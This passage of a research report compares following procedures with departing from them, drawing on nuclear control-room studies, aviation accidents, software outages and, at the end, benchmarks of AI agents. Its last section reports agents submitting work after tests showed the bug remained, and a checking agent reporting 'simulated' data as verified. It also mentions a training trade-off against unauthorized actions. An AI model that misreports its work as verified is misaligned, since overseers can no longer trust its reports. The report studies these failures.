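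Whether crews should act off-script depends on how much good or harm their actions do, as well as on the 60% success rate. If all helpful actions are equally beneficial and all the others are equally harmful, acting off-script is worthwhile on average when a harmful action does less than one and a half times as much harm as a helpful one does good. Some of the other 40% may have done no harm, which would strengthen the case for acting. But a single mistake in a nuclear plant could do far more damage than a helpful action prevents.

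The 60% is also based on actions that crews chose to take, presumably because they were fairly confident in them. If a plant pushed its crews to act off-script more often, the additional actions might succeed less often.

### Why crews stop looking

Andersen, Kozin and Maier re-examined the recordings of the five US crews for signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor information that fits what one already believes (*Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, 2018).

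In one of the two simulated scenarios, a small leak in one steam generator came just before a much larger one in another. Radiation from the larger leak could explain the readings at the smaller one, so a crew could reasonably think that only one generator was damaged. Samples from each generator could have revealed the smaller leak. All five crews tried to get them, but four gave up after entering the emergency procedures.

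The highest-scoring crew kept trying to identify what had ruptured, and its members talked about the ruptured "generator or generators," while other crews soon referred to a single one. A second crew discovered both leaks only because a worker outside the control room decided to phone in the result. In the lowest-scoring crew, two people suggested several times that the other generator might be leaking, but their supervisor disagreed and the crew did not pursue the idea.

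The same crews started the search and then dropped it, so differences between strong and weak crews can't explain the change. But other things changed when the procedures began. The larger leak was growing, the reactor was shutting down, and everyone was busier. In an analysis they describe as exploratory, Andersen and colleagues suggest that procedures which don't require a diagnosis may discourage crews from pursuing one. They also note that the American crews were operating a simulated Swedish plant, so some of their poor decisions might have been sensible at their own plants.

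The other scenario was the leak outside containment. An expert scored each crew from 1 to 5 on finding the two leaks and on cooling the reactor. Crews that searched beyond the procedure had higher overall scores on average, but separating the two kinds of task changes the picture:

| Crew | Searched for the leaks | Score for finding them | Score for cooling the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To a limited extent | 3.0 | 4 |
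| 2 | Yes | 4.0 | 4 |
| 3 | No | 1.5 | 4 |
| 4 | No | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | Yes | 3.25 | 1 |

Crews that looked for the leaks unsurprisingly scored better at finding them, but they weren't clearly better at cooling the reactor. One crew that searched got the lowest cooling score of all. The extra work of rerunning one procedure while starting another may have hurt its performance. Still, searching didn't generally slow crews down. All the crews reached the main goals of the procedures at similar speeds, although one that hadn't searched was slightly faster.

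Massaiu (2018), in *Naturalistic decision making in process control*, gives a more general account in which crews alternate between two ways of working. In "narrowing," they attend only to what the procedure refers to, which helps them carry out the steps accurately. In "holistic view," they look for other information and consider where the plant is heading. Crews have difficulty when the situation requires the holistic view and they can't shift to it. Typically, they begin to discuss the problem but then go back to reading the next step. The longer this lasts, the further they fall behind what is happening in the plant.

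In an analysis of 74 decisions, almost every switch to a wrong procedure came when a crew was stuck in this way and the written guidance was loose. If that holds elsewhere, loose guidance won't necessarily make people think more broadly. But the decisions came from four crews, which the researchers picked because they had the most difficulty.

### Strict crews or weak crews?

The Halden results seem to show that following procedures strictly makes crews worse at handling unexpected problems. Weak crews may also stick to procedures because they don't know what else to do, in which case telling them to be flexible might make things worse.

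Massaiu acknowledges that less proficient crews often follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them. The four unsuccessful cases in the 1994 study also fit this explanation. On a seven-point scale, those crews averaged 3.5 for communication and 3.0 for adaptability, compared with 4.9 and 5.2 for the rest. However, one researcher rated all the crews from videotapes that also showed how well they were doing, which could have influenced the ratings.

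The later Swedish study points the other way. Crews with better overall performance succeeded in a higher proportion of their off-script actions, but they didn't take more off-script actions than other crews. If weak crews had stuck more closely to the script, they should have taken fewer. With only six crews, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed even a strong relationship.

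*Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020), a set of slides, suggests that procedures may compensate for weak teamwork in the emergencies they were written for. In a standard emergency, the quality of a crew's shared thinking was uncorrelated with how long the diagnosis took (0.01). In a complex version, crews rated higher on shared thinking were considerably faster (−0.60). If procedures do compensate in this way, a plant that tests its crews only on standard emergencies won't find out which crews depend on the script.

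Another limitation is that the researchers designed the difficult Halden scenarios to defeat the procedures. The procedures covered almost nothing at the moments that mattered, so the results miss most of the benefit of following a script. A crew that did badly there by following the steps might do very well in the emergencies it is most likely to meet. Medical trials that score only the listed steps have the opposite weakness, because they miss any harm a script does.

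It isn't clear how often real emergencies resemble the difficult scenarios. Massaiu cites reviews in which most significant events at nuclear plants involved unusual conditions, such as several failures at once or misleading instruments. But like the incident reviews of faulty procedures, these probably leave out many emergencies that crews resolved smoothly by following the steps.

None of these studies randomly assigned crews to follow the procedures strictly or flexibly. Random assignment would distinguish between the two explanations, but it would take many more than five or six crews, and licensed operators are hard to recruit.

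### Procedures that check their own steps

Some newer control rooms have computerized procedures that read the instruments themselves, much as the automatic cockpit checklists did. Bye describes a kind modeled on the Westinghouse AP1000 reactor, in which a green check mark means the plant meets a step's condition and a red X means it doesn't.

The Halden researchers tested whether people would notice when the computer's marks were wrong. At a training center, participants without operating licenses caught the false red Xs but missed the false green check marks. A red X interrupts the work and gives people a reason to look at the instrument, but after a green check mark they can continue without looking. The participants behaved much like the chess players who looked for an alternative only when their usual method clearly failed.

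Each of these errors concerned a condition that the procedure listed. A problem the procedure doesn't list could be even harder to catch, because the screen has no mark for it, correct or incorrect. And if operators no longer look at the instruments to answer the steps, they lose the chance to notice something odd on a nearby gauge.

In a follow-up at a working plant's training simulator, the crew repeated all of the computer's checks, and the problem didn't appear. The plant's rules required these checks, and the crew had trained to do them. This suggests that overreliance on the computer isn't inevitable, though a test of one well-drilled crew in a simulator can't show whether the habit would last through years of the computer being right. Repeating every check also gives up much of the effort the computer was meant to save. Bye cites research in which confirming the computer's steps increased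 the shift supervisor's workload.

Massaiu describes an earlier French study in which operators using computerized procedures also interpreted steps for themselves, even ones that looked simple, rather than following them passively.

An experiment outside the nuclear industry shows that guidance can also fail to hold people's attention. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant. Depending on their group, they had procedures on paper, procedures on a screen, or additional suggestions from an AI system. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told them to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none of them did, because they felt they had to deal with the other alarms too.

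So people can notice problems outside their instructions when those problems trigger a flashing light and a noise. In a control room, a leak that nobody looks for has usually set off no clear alarm of its own. The students were also new to the plant and had only an hour of training, so they hadn't formed a long habit of following its procedures.

Many people given AI suggestions preferred the on-screen procedures. Some tried to follow both, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and stopped using the AI. Such a conflict could be useful if it led an operator to check the plant to find out which source was wrong, but people here mostly went back to the written procedure. The experiment didn't test whether either kind of guidance made them miss a problem that neither mentioned.

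## Accidents and field studies

Procedures nearly always fit an ordinary airline flight, unlike the hardest Halden scenarios, and pilots run the same checklists several times a day. Ben Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 such flights at three airlines and wrote down every deviation from the airline's procedures, however minor. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight.

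| Kind of deviation | Recorded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Using checklists | 194 | 28 (14%) |
| Monitoring the aircraft and the other pilot | 391 | 22 (6%) |
| Operating the aircraft | 314 | 111 (35%) |
| All | 899 | 161 (18%) |

The crews were more careful than these totals suggest. One airline's ten checklists had 197 challenges and responses, and each could go wrong in several ways, so Dismukes and Berman think pilots deviated on well under 1% of their opportunities. On the 31 flights whose outcomes they analyzed, 89% of the deviations had no visible effect. Some deviations were probably sensible. For example, pilots are supposed to call out when they are 1,000 feet from their assigned altitude, but a pilot who is listening to a controller at that moment may be right to skip the call.

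The low correction rate is more worrying, because checklists and monitoring exist to catch mistakes. First officers corrected 12% of the deviations that captains made while flying, and captains corrected 28% of those that first officers made. Captains may notice more, or first officers may be reluctant to challenge a superior, but the study's data can't separate these explanations.

### Checks that become automatic

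In 43 of the 194 checklist deviations, a pilot answered without properly looking. One captain said "Closed" when asked about the doors while looking down at his flight bag. A cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the mistake. Another captain said "On" while looking straight at a switch that was off. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, think this may have been looking without seeing, in which people see what they expect. Barshi (2021), in *Avoiding Traps*, compares a checklist answered this way to a song that pilots perform so often that they stop paying attention to the words.

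Repeating a check doesn't help much if the same expectation undermines it each time. Suppose three checks each miss 1% of errors (an invented figure). If the misses were independent, all three checks would miss only one error in a million. But a pilot who expects a switch to be in its usual position may expect it all three times. On one of Berman's flights, the first officer forgot to change a pressurization setting, and the crew then missed the error on two checklists that covered the setting.

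The same kind of oversight contributed to the crash of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 in August 2005. The plane took off from Cyprus with its pressurization set to manual, apparently because maintenance workers had left it that way. The pilots missed the setting during their preflight work and on two checklists. They then seem to have mistaken the cabin-altitude warning for another that used the same horn. They lost consciousness, and all 121 people on board died.

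The pressurization setting was on the checklist, so it wasn't a problem outside the script. But pilots who answer checklist items from habit, like reactor operators who let a computer check the steps, also lose the chance to notice something odd nearby.

In the most common checklist deviation, which Berman saw 48 times, pilots used the checklist to set up the controls instead of setting them up from memory and then verifying them with the checklist. At one airline, the memorized routine for the descent includes scanning the flight instruments for signs of failure, but the checklist doesn't, so pilots who went straight to the checklist would omit the scan. Crews corrected only one of the 48 deviations.

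As in the preflight experiment, people treated a short list intended as a minimum as the whole job, but this list replaced a longer written procedure rather than the pilots' own habits.

Berman worked alone, so nobody could test whether a second observer would have recorded the same things. He also used the direction of pilots' heads to judge where they were looking. He recorded departures from procedures, so the study can't show how often the crews missed problems that no procedure mentioned.

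### Swissair 111

On September 2, 1998, a fire broke out above the cockpit ceiling of a Swissair MD-11 flying from New York to Geneva. The aircraft crashed off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *In-flight fire leading to collision with water* gives the following times:

| Minutes and seconds after the first smell | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The pilots notice an unusual smell |
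| 2:36 | They decide that they can see smoke |
| 3:37 | They ask to divert |
| 4:58 | They choose Halifax |
| 10:16 | They decide to dump fuel before landing |
| 13:07 | They cut electrical power to the cabin |
| 13:31 | The autopilot disconnects and other systems begin to fail |
| 14:04 | They declare an emergency |
| 20:40 | The aircraft hits the water |

Swissair had one checklist for smoke from the air conditioning and another for smoke of unknown origin. The second shut down power to many systems to isolate the fault. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair Checklists for In-Flight Firefighting* explains that the manufacturer had merged the two in its operating manual in 1993, but Swissair kept them separate. With separate checklists, a crew certain that the smoke came from the air conditioning could avoid losing systems that made the aircraft easier to fly.

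This required a diagnosis the crew couldn't reliably make. The Board concluded that people can't consistently tell one kind of smoke from another by their senses. The smoke probably entered the cockpit near an air outlet, and the pilots decided it came from the air conditioning.

In the 13 minutes after the first smell, the pilots were mostly preparing to land at an unfamiliar airport at night, in an aircraft too heavy for a normal landing. The Board found no sign that they had completed any item on the air-conditioning checklist. The first recorded step from the other checklist, cutting power to the cabin, came at the end of those 13 minutes. The evidence therefore doesn't suggest that they were working through a checklist while the fire spread.

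Cutting the cabin power probably made conditions in the cockpit worse. It stopped fans that had been drawing air toward the back of the aircraft, so hot gases began to flow forward. The step was meant to help isolate a faulty component, but by then the fire was spreading through the insulation and no longer depended on the component that had started it.

People disagreed for years over whether the crew could have saved the aircraft by hurrying. *Pilot tactics queried* (Koring, 2000) reported that simulations showed the pilots might have landed if they had understood the danger and begun an emergency descent immediately. The Board's final report concluded that they couldn't have kept control for long enough to land. A perfect emergency descent would have had to begin at about the time the pilots asked to divert, and would have reached the runway about 16 minutes after the first smell, nearly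 three minutes after the aircraft's systems began failing.

The pilots noticed the smell and diverted within five minutes, but they misinterpreted the smoke. A separate checklist for the less serious kind of smoke may have encouraged this mistake, but the Board thought the pilots would probably not have started a single combined checklist any earlier. Their interpretation was also reasonable, since reviews cited by the Flight Safety Foundation (2001) found that smells and smoke in flight rarely turn into uncontrolled fires.

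The checklists would have been a poor guide even for a crew that suspected a fire. The checklist for smoke of unknown origin typically took 20 to 30 minutes to complete, and landing appeared only in its last item.

### US Airways 1549

On January 15, 2009, a US Airways Airbus A320 struck a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust, and the captain landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board survived.

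The crew used the checklist for the failure of both engines, the most suitable one they had. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the official US accident report, explains that Airbus had designed the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, where its aircraft mostly flew. The geese struck at less than 3,000 feet. The crew completed about a third of the three-page checklist and never reached the part about landing on water.

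Following the checklist, the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight the engines. The engines were still burning fuel, but they were too badly damaged for the pilots to restore thrust. The NTSB thought it unreasonable to expect pilots to work this out in the time available. Their training wouldn't have led them to expect it either, because at least one engine always restarted in US Airways' simulator exercises.

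Immediately after the bird strike, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. This kept the aircraft's computerized protections working, including one against stalling. Starting the unit was on the checklist, but the crew would not have reached that step in time by following the checklist in order.

The checklist may not have done much harm. If the crew hadn't tried to relight the engines, they would have had more time for useful steps, but they probably still couldn't have returned to an airport. In simulations, pilots could reach a runway only if they turned toward it immediately after the bird strike, and the one attempt with a realistic 35-second delay failed.

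The crew might also have benefited from reading the second part of the checklist, which gave the best gliding speed. The captain thought he was flying at that speed, but he was below it for most of the descent, and the low speed near the water contributed to a hard impact. He already knew what speed he wanted, though, so a written reminder might not have helped. The NTSB attributed his difficulty holding that speed partly to stress and workload.

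The checklist mainly hindered the pilots' actions, by directing effort to a repair that couldn't work. But it occupied only the first officer, while the captain flew the aircraft, spoke to the controllers and chose to land on the river. A lone operator following the same three-page checklist would have had nobody else to look outside for a place to land.

The NTSB warned that pilots can become "stuck" in a checklist, following steps that don't suit the emergency. It recommended new checklists and training for losing both engines at low altitude. After Swissair 111, an international group had likewise responded to a bad smoke checklist by writing a shorter one that prompted crews to consider landing immediately.

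### Qantas 32

On November 4, 2010, an engine burst on a Qantas Airbus A380 that had just left Singapore, and debris damaged the aircraft's structure and many of its systems. The ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013), the official Australian report, reports that the crew completed the required actions for many failures and landed safely.

The aircraft's electronic monitor displayed messages about the faults, each with a procedure to follow. The pilots considered returning at once or climbing, but decided to stay at the same altitude while they dealt with the messages. This took 50 minutes, with the autopilot flying, according to Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response*. The pilots then discussed how controllable the aircraft was and tested its handling before approaching the runway.

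Some of the procedures didn't suit the damaged aircraft. The loss of fuel was upsetting its balance, but the crew couldn't move fuel between tanks as required because they didn't know how badly the fuel system was damaged, the Financial Mirror reported. There were also too many faults for the computer that calculated the landing distance, so the pilots left some out. The computer then calculated that the aircraft would stop with 100 meters of runway to spare.

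The crew also looked for information that the monitor couldn't show. The second officer went into the cabin to see the damage, and the Flight Safety Foundation describes passengers stopping him to point out things that looked wrong on the outside of the aircraft.

The automated procedures helped the pilots more with noticing faults than with interpreting them. A crew scanning the instruments could hardly have found so many faults so quickly, but the pilots still had to judge which instructions made sense for an aircraft in that condition.

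The crew also spent most of an hour working through the procedures, which they could do because the aircraft was still flying. If they had had as little time as the Swissair crew, they would have crashed before they finished reading. They also had five pilots in the cockpit of an aircraft designed for two, and HuffPost doubted that a smaller crew could have managed as well.

### Skipped steps and wrong adaptations

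Crews have also crashed because they left out steps that were on the list. In *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, Dismukes and Berman (2008) looked at 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and didn't catch the omission with the checklist.

Flaps extend from the wings to give extra lift at low speed. In August 1987, August 1988 and August 2008, airliners tried to take off without their flaps set, and each time the warning system failed to alert the crew. In the 1987 accident, a Northwest Airlines jet crashed at Detroit, and the NTSB concluded that the crew hadn't used the taxi checklist. Following it strictly would have saved the aircraft, because it included a check of the flaps.

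In *Failure to Adapt or Adaptations That Fail*, Dekker (2003) describes two ways people can get into trouble with procedures. They may keep following a procedure despite signs that it doesn't fit, or depart from it without knowing enough about the situation and make things worse. An investigator can blame them afterward for inflexibility in the first case and for disobedience in the second.

An organization that demands stricter adherence to procedures will probably prevent some wrong adaptations, but its operators will more often fail to adapt. Encouraging flexibility reduces failures to adapt but leads to more wrong adaptations. Dekker instead proposes making people better at judging when and how to adapt, and finding out why their everyday practice differs from the written procedure.

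An invented example shows why judgment matters. Suppose operators use a procedure 1,000 times, and it fits the situation 950 times. Strict operators never depart from it. Flexible operators depart from it in 40 of the 50 cases where they should, but also in 95 of the 950 where they shouldn't. Operators with better judgment reduce those 95 mistaken departures to 19.

| Operators | Failures to adapt | Wrong adaptations | Total |
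|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Flexible | 10 | 95 | 105 |
| Flexible, with better judgment | 10 | 19 | 29 |

The flexible operators do worst because the procedure usually fits, which gives them many more chances to depart from it wrongly. But if a failure to adapt does more than about 2.4 times as much damage as a wrong adaptation, even the flexible operators with ordinary judgment do better than the strict ones. The example assumes that every adaptation succeeds when the procedure doesn't fit. This favors the flexible operators, since only about 60% of off-script actions in the Halden study of six crews had a positive effect.

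People saw Swissair 111 as a failure to adapt for as long as they believed a faster descent could have saved the aircraft. On US Airways 1549, the captain adapted successfully by starting the auxiliary power unit out of sequence. If he had skipped a step that turned out to matter, the NTSB might have listed the same willingness to depart from the sequence as a cause of the accident.

### Software outages

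*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, says that repairs take on average roughly a third as long with a prepared "playbook" (Google's word for a runbook) as when people improvise. The book also warns that no playbook can replace engineers who can think on their feet.

The book doesn't explain how Google measured this, and an average could hide a loss on unfamiliar problems. Suppose that every outage takes 60 minutes to repair without a runbook. With one, the 90% of outages that it covers take 12 minutes, but the other 10% take 92 minutes because engineers first try steps that don't apply. The new average is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 92, or 20 minutes. That is a threefold improvement, even though the unfamiliar outages now last about 50% longer. (These numbers are invented, and Google's engineers may well have become faster at both kinds.)

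Google's book also describes how mental set can affect an engineer on call. If the same alert goes off four times in a week, and an outside system caused the first three, it is tempting to assume it also caused the fourth. A runbook could strengthen this habit by listing the usual cause under the alert's name, or weaken it by including a step to confirm the cause first.

Engineers take similar shortcuts without a runbook. In *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, Allspaw (2015) studied how a team at Etsy, the online marketplace where he was an executive, resolved an outage during a busy shopping period. The engineers first looked for a recent software change that could explain it. When they found none, they considered any other possible contributor they could think of. They favored those that came to mind most easily because the symptoms resembled those of a recent problem or an old one that had been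 hard to diagnose.

These are reasonable ways to search when customers are waiting, and recent changes do cause many outages. But an engineer who searches this way and settles on the wrong cause while using a runbook might have done the same without it. Allspaw studied a single outage without a comparison group, so his study can't show whether a runbook would have widened or narrowed the search.

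The STELLA report (2017) came out of a workshop where engineers and researchers compared difficult outages at several companies. It describes how each engineer has only a partial and often outdated picture of the system, and may discover this only when something fails. It uses "dark debt" for weaknesses that arise from unexpected interactions between parts of a system and stay invisible until they cause trouble, so no runbook covers them. The participants had chosen incidents worth discussing, so the workshop can't show how common such outages are.

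In a large outage at Cloudflare in November 2025, engineers first suspected a familiar but wrong cause. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and defends them against attacks. According to the company's account, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's software used to identify automated visitors. The file exceeded a built-in limit, and the software that read it crashed.

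The engineers initially suspected a huge attack that was flooding the service with traffic. There had been several such attacks recently, and the symptoms were misleading. The system produced a new file every five minutes, and at first only some of the files were faulty, so the service kept recovering and failing again. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page also went down. It ran on separate infrastructure, so some of the engineers thought an attacker was targeting both.

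The engineers also spent time trying to relieve a storage service that was failing because of the original fault. About two hours after the errors began, they were confident that the file was the cause, and most traffic was flowing normally about an hour later.

Cloudflare's engineers noticed the problem within minutes and acted on it immediately, but had trouble interpreting it. Cloudflare doesn't blame a runbook for the delay. The engineers' recent experience seems to have been enough to lead them to the wrong cause.

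### Hindsight and missing cases

Knowing how an accident ended makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. A reader who knows about the fire on Swissair 111 can easily see the first smell as a reason to land immediately, but the pilots had to judge it against many earlier flights on which a similar smell had proved harmless.

Hindsight can also make an ordinary lapse look like a cause. In Berman's 60 flights, eight crews continued unstable approaches that the airline's rules required them to abandon, and all eight landed safely. If one had crashed, investigators would have had good reason to mention the broken rule, but they would also have needed to know how often crews break it without consequences.

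Official reports may not reveal what the operators were thinking. QF32 (2013), the website for the Qantas captain's book, praises the ATSB's account of what the pilots did but complains that it doesn't explain why or how they did it. Although the website promotes the book, the complaint is fair when the aim is to separate what operators noticed from how they interpreted it. For example, a recording can show that a crew didn't mention an instrument, but not whether they saw it.

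Selection causes a different problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that strict operators meet 1,000 off-script anomalies in a year and mishandle 10% of them, while flexible operators meet 200 and mishandle 20%. Investigators will have 100 failures by strict operators and 40 by flexible operators. About 71% of the failures will involve strict operators, even though they mishandled a smaller share of their anomalies.

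Calculating the real rates would require counting the anomalies that people caught, and hardly anyone records those. As one of Berman's flights was taxiing from the gate, a ground controller gave another aircraft instructions that would have brought the two nose to nose. The first officer heard them, recognized the conflict and challenged the controller. No incident followed, so the catch would probably have gone unrecorded without an observer in the cockpit.

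## Tests of AI agents that follow written procedures

AI agents are in some ways easier to study than pilots or engineers. Software can record everything an agent reads and does, so researchers can see the problems it catches as clearly as the ones it misses. They can also run the same incident hundreds of times, with and without a runbook. Some of the main tests of 2025 and 2026 measured whether procedures help agents finish tasks, and others measured whether agents react to unexpected information, but none gave the same agent an off-script anomaly both with and without a runbook.

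### How an agent runs a runbook

A program called a harness connects a language model to tools such as a command line. The model reads its task and the runbook, then writes a command. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads before choosing its next command. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes each turn of this loop as reasoning, an action and an observation, and calls the growing record a trace.

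In a hypothetical example, step 3 of a runbook restarts a database and step 4 tests a connection to it. The agent runs the restart command, and the output includes a warning that the disk is 98% full and ends with "started". The agent goes on to step 4, the connection works, and it reports that the runbook succeeded. The nearly full disk is a problem outside the script, and the warning has been in the agent's context since step 3.

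If the restart command hadn't printed the warning, the agent could have learned about the disk only by running a command that wasn't in the runbook. So an agent may miss a problem because it never looked, like the preflight pilots who made few checks beyond their list. It may also have the information and not use it, like the radiologists who looked directly at the gorilla. The trace shows which happened, but it is less reliable for showing how the agent interpreted a warning, because a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the model.

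Many agent harnesses keep procedures in separate files, and the agent opens the ones that seem relevant. One common format is the Skill, a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts or worked examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a count of about two million Skills. An agent that opens the wrong Skill is like a medical team that misreads a heart rhythm and picks up the wrong instructions.

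### Human causes that may carry over

Boredom and fatigue shouldn't affect an agent. When it runs a checklist for the thousandth time, it doesn't remember the earlier runs unless someone has given it notes about them, so it has no reason to report that a door is closed just because it always has been. For the same reason, the kind of mental set that students developed by practicing the water-jar recipe shouldn't build up from one run to the next.

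Training could produce a similar habit, though. Developers often train agents on records of successful work, in which each command's output fits the plan. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model trained this way learns to find and act on the information it expects, but never learns to react to anything else. If they are right, the model is most like a pilot who has practiced only predictable emergencies.

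Agents may also learn to prioritize finishing the task. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off OpenAI faced in September 2026 between making a model more persistent on difficult tasks and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorized actions. Even without fear of a manager, a model rewarded in training for completing the listed steps, but not for mentioning a full disk, has an incentive like that of the engineer who is safe from blame while following the runbook.

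Limited attention is harder to classify. An agent doesn't have to look away from the gauges to read the checklist, because both are in the same text. But a long text can still interfere with its work. *Aegis* (2025) examined failures by agents running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model now well out of date. In 33% to 88% of the failures, depending on the kind of work, the agent already had the information it needed but used it wrongly. The model could consistently do the same operations correctly when given them on their own.

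*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025), an early study of mental set in language models, gave math problems to GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1. Worked examples improved the models' answers without changing how many steps the models took. The study interprets the models' need for several steps on simple problems as a sign of mental set, but the models might need those steps to get the answer right. Luchins's experiment showed more specifically that a familiar method kept people from seeing a shorter one.

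### Whether procedures help agents

In 2025, the main worry was that agents didn't follow procedures well enough. Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) built *SOP-Bench*, a set of more than 1,800 tasks based on standard operating procedures for ten kinds of work, including inspecting aircraft and handling dangerous goods. They used a language model to write the procedures, had people check them, and then added redundant details and unneeded tools to make some as messy as real ones. Two common agent designs succeeded on 27% and 48% of the tasks. Agents given many more tools than they needed chose a wrong one almost every time.

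These results are now out of date, and they concern only problems the procedure covered. A similarly named benchmark, *SOPBench* (2025), also tested whether agents followed routines and constraints. An agent could get full marks on such a test and still ignore everything outside the procedure.

Li and colleagues tested whether written procedures help AI agents complete tasks. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without curated Skills for each type of task. With Skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and much smaller in software engineering (11.6 points), perhaps because models already know more about software.

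Bad procedures lowered agents' success rates. When Li and colleagues had agents write their own Skills before starting, their success rate was 8 to 12 points lower than the same agents' rate without Skills. Some agents never found the Skills they had written, and others followed instructions that were stated confidently but wrong.

Even good procedures sometimes seem to hurt performance. *SoK* (2026) reviews an earlier version of the benchmark, in which agents did worse with curated Skills on 16 of 84 tasks. Some of those drops could be chance, but the largest was 39.3 points, on a task where the model already did well alone and the Skill gave conflicting guidance. Similarly, the checklist may have disrupted the radiologists' own way of searching. Moderately detailed Skills raised success by 18.8 points, while exhaustive ones lowered it by 2.9.

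*When Skills Don't Help* (2026) reports a smaller comparison on offensive cybersecurity, in which an agent succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts without Skills and 38 of 45 with a set of templates. The difference of three attempts could easily be due to chance.

All these tests score only what an automatic check of the final result covers. They may therefore miss much of the harm a procedure does, as may the medical trials that scored the listed steps.

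### Incidents that need a diagnosis

Incident-response benchmarks are more relevant to this report's question, because the agent has to find out what is wrong. Agents still had difficulty with this in 2026. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a set of 20 human-made operations tasks, cites results from ITBench-AA, a benchmark of corporate IT work on which the leading models scored below 50%.

Procedures can also help with diagnosis. *Flow-of-Action* (2025) describes a team of agents that follows standard operating procedures when tracing a fault, which makes the agents less likely to invent steps. It reports that the system works well, but this doesn't show how the system handles a fault that none of the procedures cover.

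An agent can also reach a correct diagnosis with very little investigation. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) points out that ordinary scoring gives equal credit to two agents that name the right cause, even if only one of them collected the evidence for it. An agent whose runbook names the usual cause could do well under this scoring by repeating it.

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) aims to distinguish real investigation from "alert parroting", where an agent repeats the alert as its conclusion. It has 794 test cases built from 129 patterns of real security incidents and gives credit only for findings with concrete evidence. The researchers' own agent identified 97.1% of the real threats, rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, and made an average of 5.67 new findings per case.

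An agent that agreed with every alert would have scored 100% on real attacks and 0% on false alarms, so this one did more than repeat the alerts. But it erred more often by accepting false alarms than by dismissing real attacks, as automation bias would predict. That tendency may be reasonable in security work, where missing an attack usually does more harm than investigating a false alarm.

Most of these benchmarks present one fault at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) has agents run a live system continuously while faults overlap, so researchers can see whether an agent repairing one fault overlooks another, much as a radiologist who finds one abnormality is more likely to miss the next. The benchmark doesn't compare agents that have a runbook with agents that don't.

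### Information that agents see and ignore

Engländer and colleagues tested how agents react to something useful they weren't looking for. They put the complete solution to each task in the agent's environment, usually as a file called "solution.sh" in its working folder. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email and calendars, they added a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". They counted how often the agent saw the solution and how often it opened or used it.

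These are the results for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download:

| Tasks | Saw the solution | Used it | Of runs that saw it and didn't use it, share whose reasoning never mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 81% | 37% | 50% |
| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | 98% | 17% | 97% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks) | 98% | 0.5% | 78% |

An agent might leave a solution unused because using it seems dishonest or because it suspects a trap, so Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agent's reasoning in the three turns after each time it saw the solution. The model found no cases of suspicion, and the agent said it preferred its own approach in at most 5% of cases. Usually the agent didn't mention the solution, or mentioned it and went on with its plan. Changing the file's name made little difference.

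The agent could use the solution when something drew attention to it. In one variation on Terminal-Bench, the researchers interrupted the agent when it first saw the file and asked whether anything it had observed might be relevant. Use of the solution rose from 37% to 53%.

Three other changes made a difference:

- More reasoning helped. With the model set to think briefly, it used the solution in 11% of Terminal-Bench runs, compared with 37% when it thought at length.
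- An extra tool hurt. When the agent had a dedicated file editor as well as a command line, it completed more software repairs but used the solution less often.
- Narrow training had mixed effects. On AppWorld, a model trained on AppWorld tasks succeeded on 44.2% of first attempts, and one trained on a broader range of tasks succeeded on 34.5%. But the narrowly trained model used the solution in only 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3%.

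The last two results resemble the findings in people. The file editor made the ordinary work easier and gave the agents less reason to look around. Narrow training, like predictable practice in the simulator, improved performance on familiar tasks but seems to have made the unfamiliar opportunity harder to use.

But a ready-made solution isn't an off-script anomaly, because ignoring it does no damage. A warning or an error message might get more attention than a file in a list. The models tested were also well behind the best models of late 2026. Extra reasoning helped, which suggests that stronger models would do better.

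Agents also ignore evidence of real problems. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) collected cases in which coding agents ran a test, got output showing that the bug was still there, and submitted their work anyway. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyzed long runs that had failed. In 68 of them, or 72%, the agent's record contained something that contradicted its mistake before the failure became visible. The agents acted on it in 7 of those runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. In one case, a checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

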